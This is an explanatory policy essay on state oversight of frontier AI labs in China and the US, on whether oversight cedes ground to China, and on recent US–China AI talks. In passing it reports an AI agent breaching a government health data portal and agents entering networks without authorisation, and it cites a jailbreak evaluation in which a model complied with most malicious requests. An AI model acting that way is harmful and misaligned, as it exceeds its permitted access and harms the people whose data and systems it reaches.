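China meets the definition's condition of private ownership, with some exceptions. A state-backed fund has owned 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021 and can appoint one of its three directors. One director can't outvote the other two, but the company may not feel free to ignore the fund's appointee. China also clearly meets the condition of repeated examination.

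China's system lacks adequate legal limits on government oversight. Chinese companies can sue government agencies, and sometimes win, but the Data Security Law of 2021 makes the result of a national security review final. Administrative guidance may also leave companies with no written decision to challenge.

In July 2021, for example, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the CAC opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later Didi paid a fine of about $1.2 billion, and it couldn't register new users again until January 2023. Anthropic, by contrast, could make the Pentagon defend its actions in open court, even though it lost one of its two cases.

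The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in her 2024 book *High Wire* that Chinese regulation of technology companies swings between leniency and sudden crackdowns. A lab can have good relations with officials for years and still not know what they will tolerate next month. China's system is therefore closer to soft nationalisation than to the middle path, even though its labs are private and its officials examine them often.

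An overseer could keep people safe without court-enforceable limits, which a critic could say protect companies. A regulator that can halt any model at once could, for example, act quickly in an emergency. But when nobody outside the government can restrict an overseer's purposes, officials may use oversight to protect the government from criticism. They designed much of the registration test, a demanding examination with thousands of questions and fixed pass marks, to do this.

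### Beijing's account, and why it hasn't seized the labs

The Chinese government describes its policy as "coordinating development and security". Under this policy, innovation and control belong in the same plan, and the 2023 registration rules give them equal weight. Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026).

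The Cairo Review adds that China is officially committed to supporting private business as well as state enterprises, and that a 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed this commitment. State-owned companies are expanding their computing capacity, and the current five-year plan covers public purchases of computing services, model evaluation and risk management. The government can use all of these to bring a lab into national projects while leaving it formally independent.

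Seizing a lab could destroy much of what makes it valuable. Its best researchers might leave, and those who stayed might have to satisfy an official before trying an unusual idea. Chinese labs also compete hard with one another and use open research from abroad, which would be difficult inside a ministry. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would consider a takeover only in exceptional conditions, such as a war over Taiwan or an indispensable lab's refusal to follow guidance. Even then, Beijing would probably tighten licences and demand access first.

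Milder steering can also slow a lab down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips, which proved unreliable. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia's chips for training. This is one case based on unnamed sources, but it fits The Cairo Review's warning that China could gradually steer its labs too much.

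### The argument from competition

Many Americans oppose oversight because of China, even if they accept that AI can be dangerous. Bessent, for example, said that US labs must keep their lead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

1. Oversight slows down a country's labs.
2. A rival would use the time to catch up or overtake them.
3. A world in which the rival led would be less safe or less free.

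How much a delay matters depends first on the size of the American lead. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. Most of the leading Chinese models had open weights, which anyone could download. If models' time horizons (the length of task they can complete) double every four months, a model seven months ahead can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long.

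Other measures show a smaller gap. On a website where users compare two anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from about 9% in January 2024 to under 2% a year later, according to Stanford's AI Index. These users mostly judge short conversations, which reveal little about how well a model can work alone for a day.

Both estimates predate the strongest models of 2026. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* more recently quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that the United States still had an advantage but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

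### Does oversight slow labs down?

A review that delays only a model's release slows a lab much less over time than one that stops training. If the lab keeps training its next model while officials examine the current one, every release comes out late by the same amount, but the delays add up if it has to stop training during each review.

The table assumes a seven-month lead, three new models a year and a rival that faces no delays. The periods match the early access in the June 2026 order, a provisional halt under the FRONTIER Act and the longest NSA review in Gottheimer's bill.

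| Delay for each model | If only the release waits | If training stops too |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Lead in releases falls to 6 months and stays there | Lead disappears in about 2.4 years |
| 45 days | Falls to 5.5 months | About 1.6 years |
| 60 days | Falls to 5 months | About 1.2 years |

This is close to a worst case for oversight. The FRONTIER Act's halt is for emergencies, so it wouldn't apply to every model, and the June order is voluntary. A lab can also start a government test before it has finished its own.

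There is little public evidence that government testing has delayed releases. American labs kept releasing models while CAISI ran its evaluations, but those tests were voluntary, so this is weaker evidence about compulsory ones. The best-documented government interruption, the June suspension of two Anthropic models, lasted 19 days.

Chinese labs also face delays, since registration can take months. They narrowed the gap with American labs by some measures while the CAC was examining their products, so fast progress is possible under repeated oversight. But followers can copy methods that a leader had to discover, and registration doesn't restrict research inside a lab. China's experience is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if officials could stop an American training run.

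### Would China use the time?

A Chinese lab would keep working during an American pause, but it might not gain a full month from each month of delay, partly because its computing power is limited. Washington doesn't license the sale to China of any chip more advanced than the H200, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Bessent says China's own chips are "many years behind", although he had an interest in defending the administration's policy. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators expect such restrictions to speed up China's push for self-sufficiency.

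A delayed release can also slow a follower down. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so they could train their own models on its answers. Labs that copy a model this way can't start until they can use it, so a pause before release reduces the leader's advantage less than a pause in training does.

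### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

In September 2025, the American testing centre found serious safety weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre's duties include promoting American AI, so an independent check would be valuable, but the difference is very large.

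However, the best-known accidents have come from American labs. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. In another case, VOA reported, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Chinese labs may have had similar accidents and not disclosed them. If the main danger is that people lose control of a very capable model, how carefully a lab tests the model matters more than the lab's nationality.

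The argument from competition is stronger on freedom. Chinese rules require chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects, and a Chinese lead would spread models trained that way. Foreign users can retrain an open model to remove the censorship, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but most of them probably won't.

An authoritarian government with the best AI would have a stronger army and police force. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved with the military, and notes that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. But a senior American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military.

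This premise is plausible, but it depends partly on how the American government behaves. If it won the race by forcing American labs to drop their limits on domestic surveillance, Americans would lose some of the freedom the race was supposed to protect.

### Could intervention drive customers to Chinese models?

The Cairo Review makes a different competitive argument, that American labs could lose foreign customers. If Washington can switch off an American model without explaining why, a foreign bank or ministry may prefer a Chinese model whose weights it can download, because no government can remotely switch off a copy running on the customer's own computers. The June suspension of Anthropic's models showed that the risk of losing access is real.

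It's too early to tell how many customers have changed suppliers because of the suspension. Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of new open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, and American ones for 15.8%, according to researchers from MIT and Hugging Face. That was well before the suspension, so price and ease of use were probably enough to attract many users. Beijing also courts foreign governments directly, and signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, Asia Times reported.

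Chinese developers may not keep their models open either. In May 2026, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency said that developers of previously open Chinese models were turning to closed ones, though Z.ai published new weights the following month. Customers can keep the weights they have already downloaded, but they have no guarantee that the next version's will be published.

This argument mainly supports predictable oversight. Foreign customers could plan around a law with published grounds, fixed time limits and a right to keep essential services running during a dispute. Leaving the June arrangements unchanged would preserve the uncertainty that worries those customers.

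### Can oversight protect a lead?

Oversight could also help a country keep its lead by making labs protect their weights. Suppose a security requirement delays a model by a month, and theft of the weights would erase the whole seven-month lead. The requirement would save more time than it lost if it reduced the chance of theft by more than about 14 percentage points (one in seven). That is a large reduction for a single precaution, but many precautions don't delay a release at all. For example, a lab can restrict which employees may copy the weights while it continues training.

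Security duties don't by themselves justify a power to stop models, but they do weaken the claim that regulation only helps China.

Supporters also argue that a government has to understand its own labs before it can make useful agreements with a rival. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents to tell each other about. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, a rule that may cover some break-ins by AI agents. The United States still has no federal reporting law for frontier labs.

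Domestic oversight wouldn't be enough to verify an agreement. If Chinese inspectors reported that no lab was training a forbidden model, American officials would still need a way to check that. They might compare the report with satellite images of data centres or records of chip purchases, but a skilled cheat might evade both checks. A reporting system would at least give the two governments the same kind of information to discuss.

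### The US–China dialogue since September

Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next round was due by November. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", while Beijing calls it AI. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

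The experts VOA interviewed disagreed on when to use the channel. Triolo suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. If an American agent entered a Chinese company's network without permission but did no damage, Washington might alert Beijing under Triolo's approach but not under Chan's. A low threshold would provide earlier warnings but require each side to reveal more about its labs.

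Bessent set out larger aims on 10 November, when he said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help both sides without giving away a model, though a rival might learn something about hacking from a good test for dangerous hacking skills.

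After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The pledge goes further than one Xi made with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has explained how the pledge would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer who had ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets might satisfy the wording without exercising real judgement.

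Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China, but in Shenzhen that same week he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

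Competition continued throughout the talks. The Commerce Department issued its restrictions on renting chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. McGuire thinks the limited September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship can support. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and could make the incident channel much more useful by agreeing on a threshold for alerts and naming the technical staff who would answer them. Neither step requires either country to slow down its labs.
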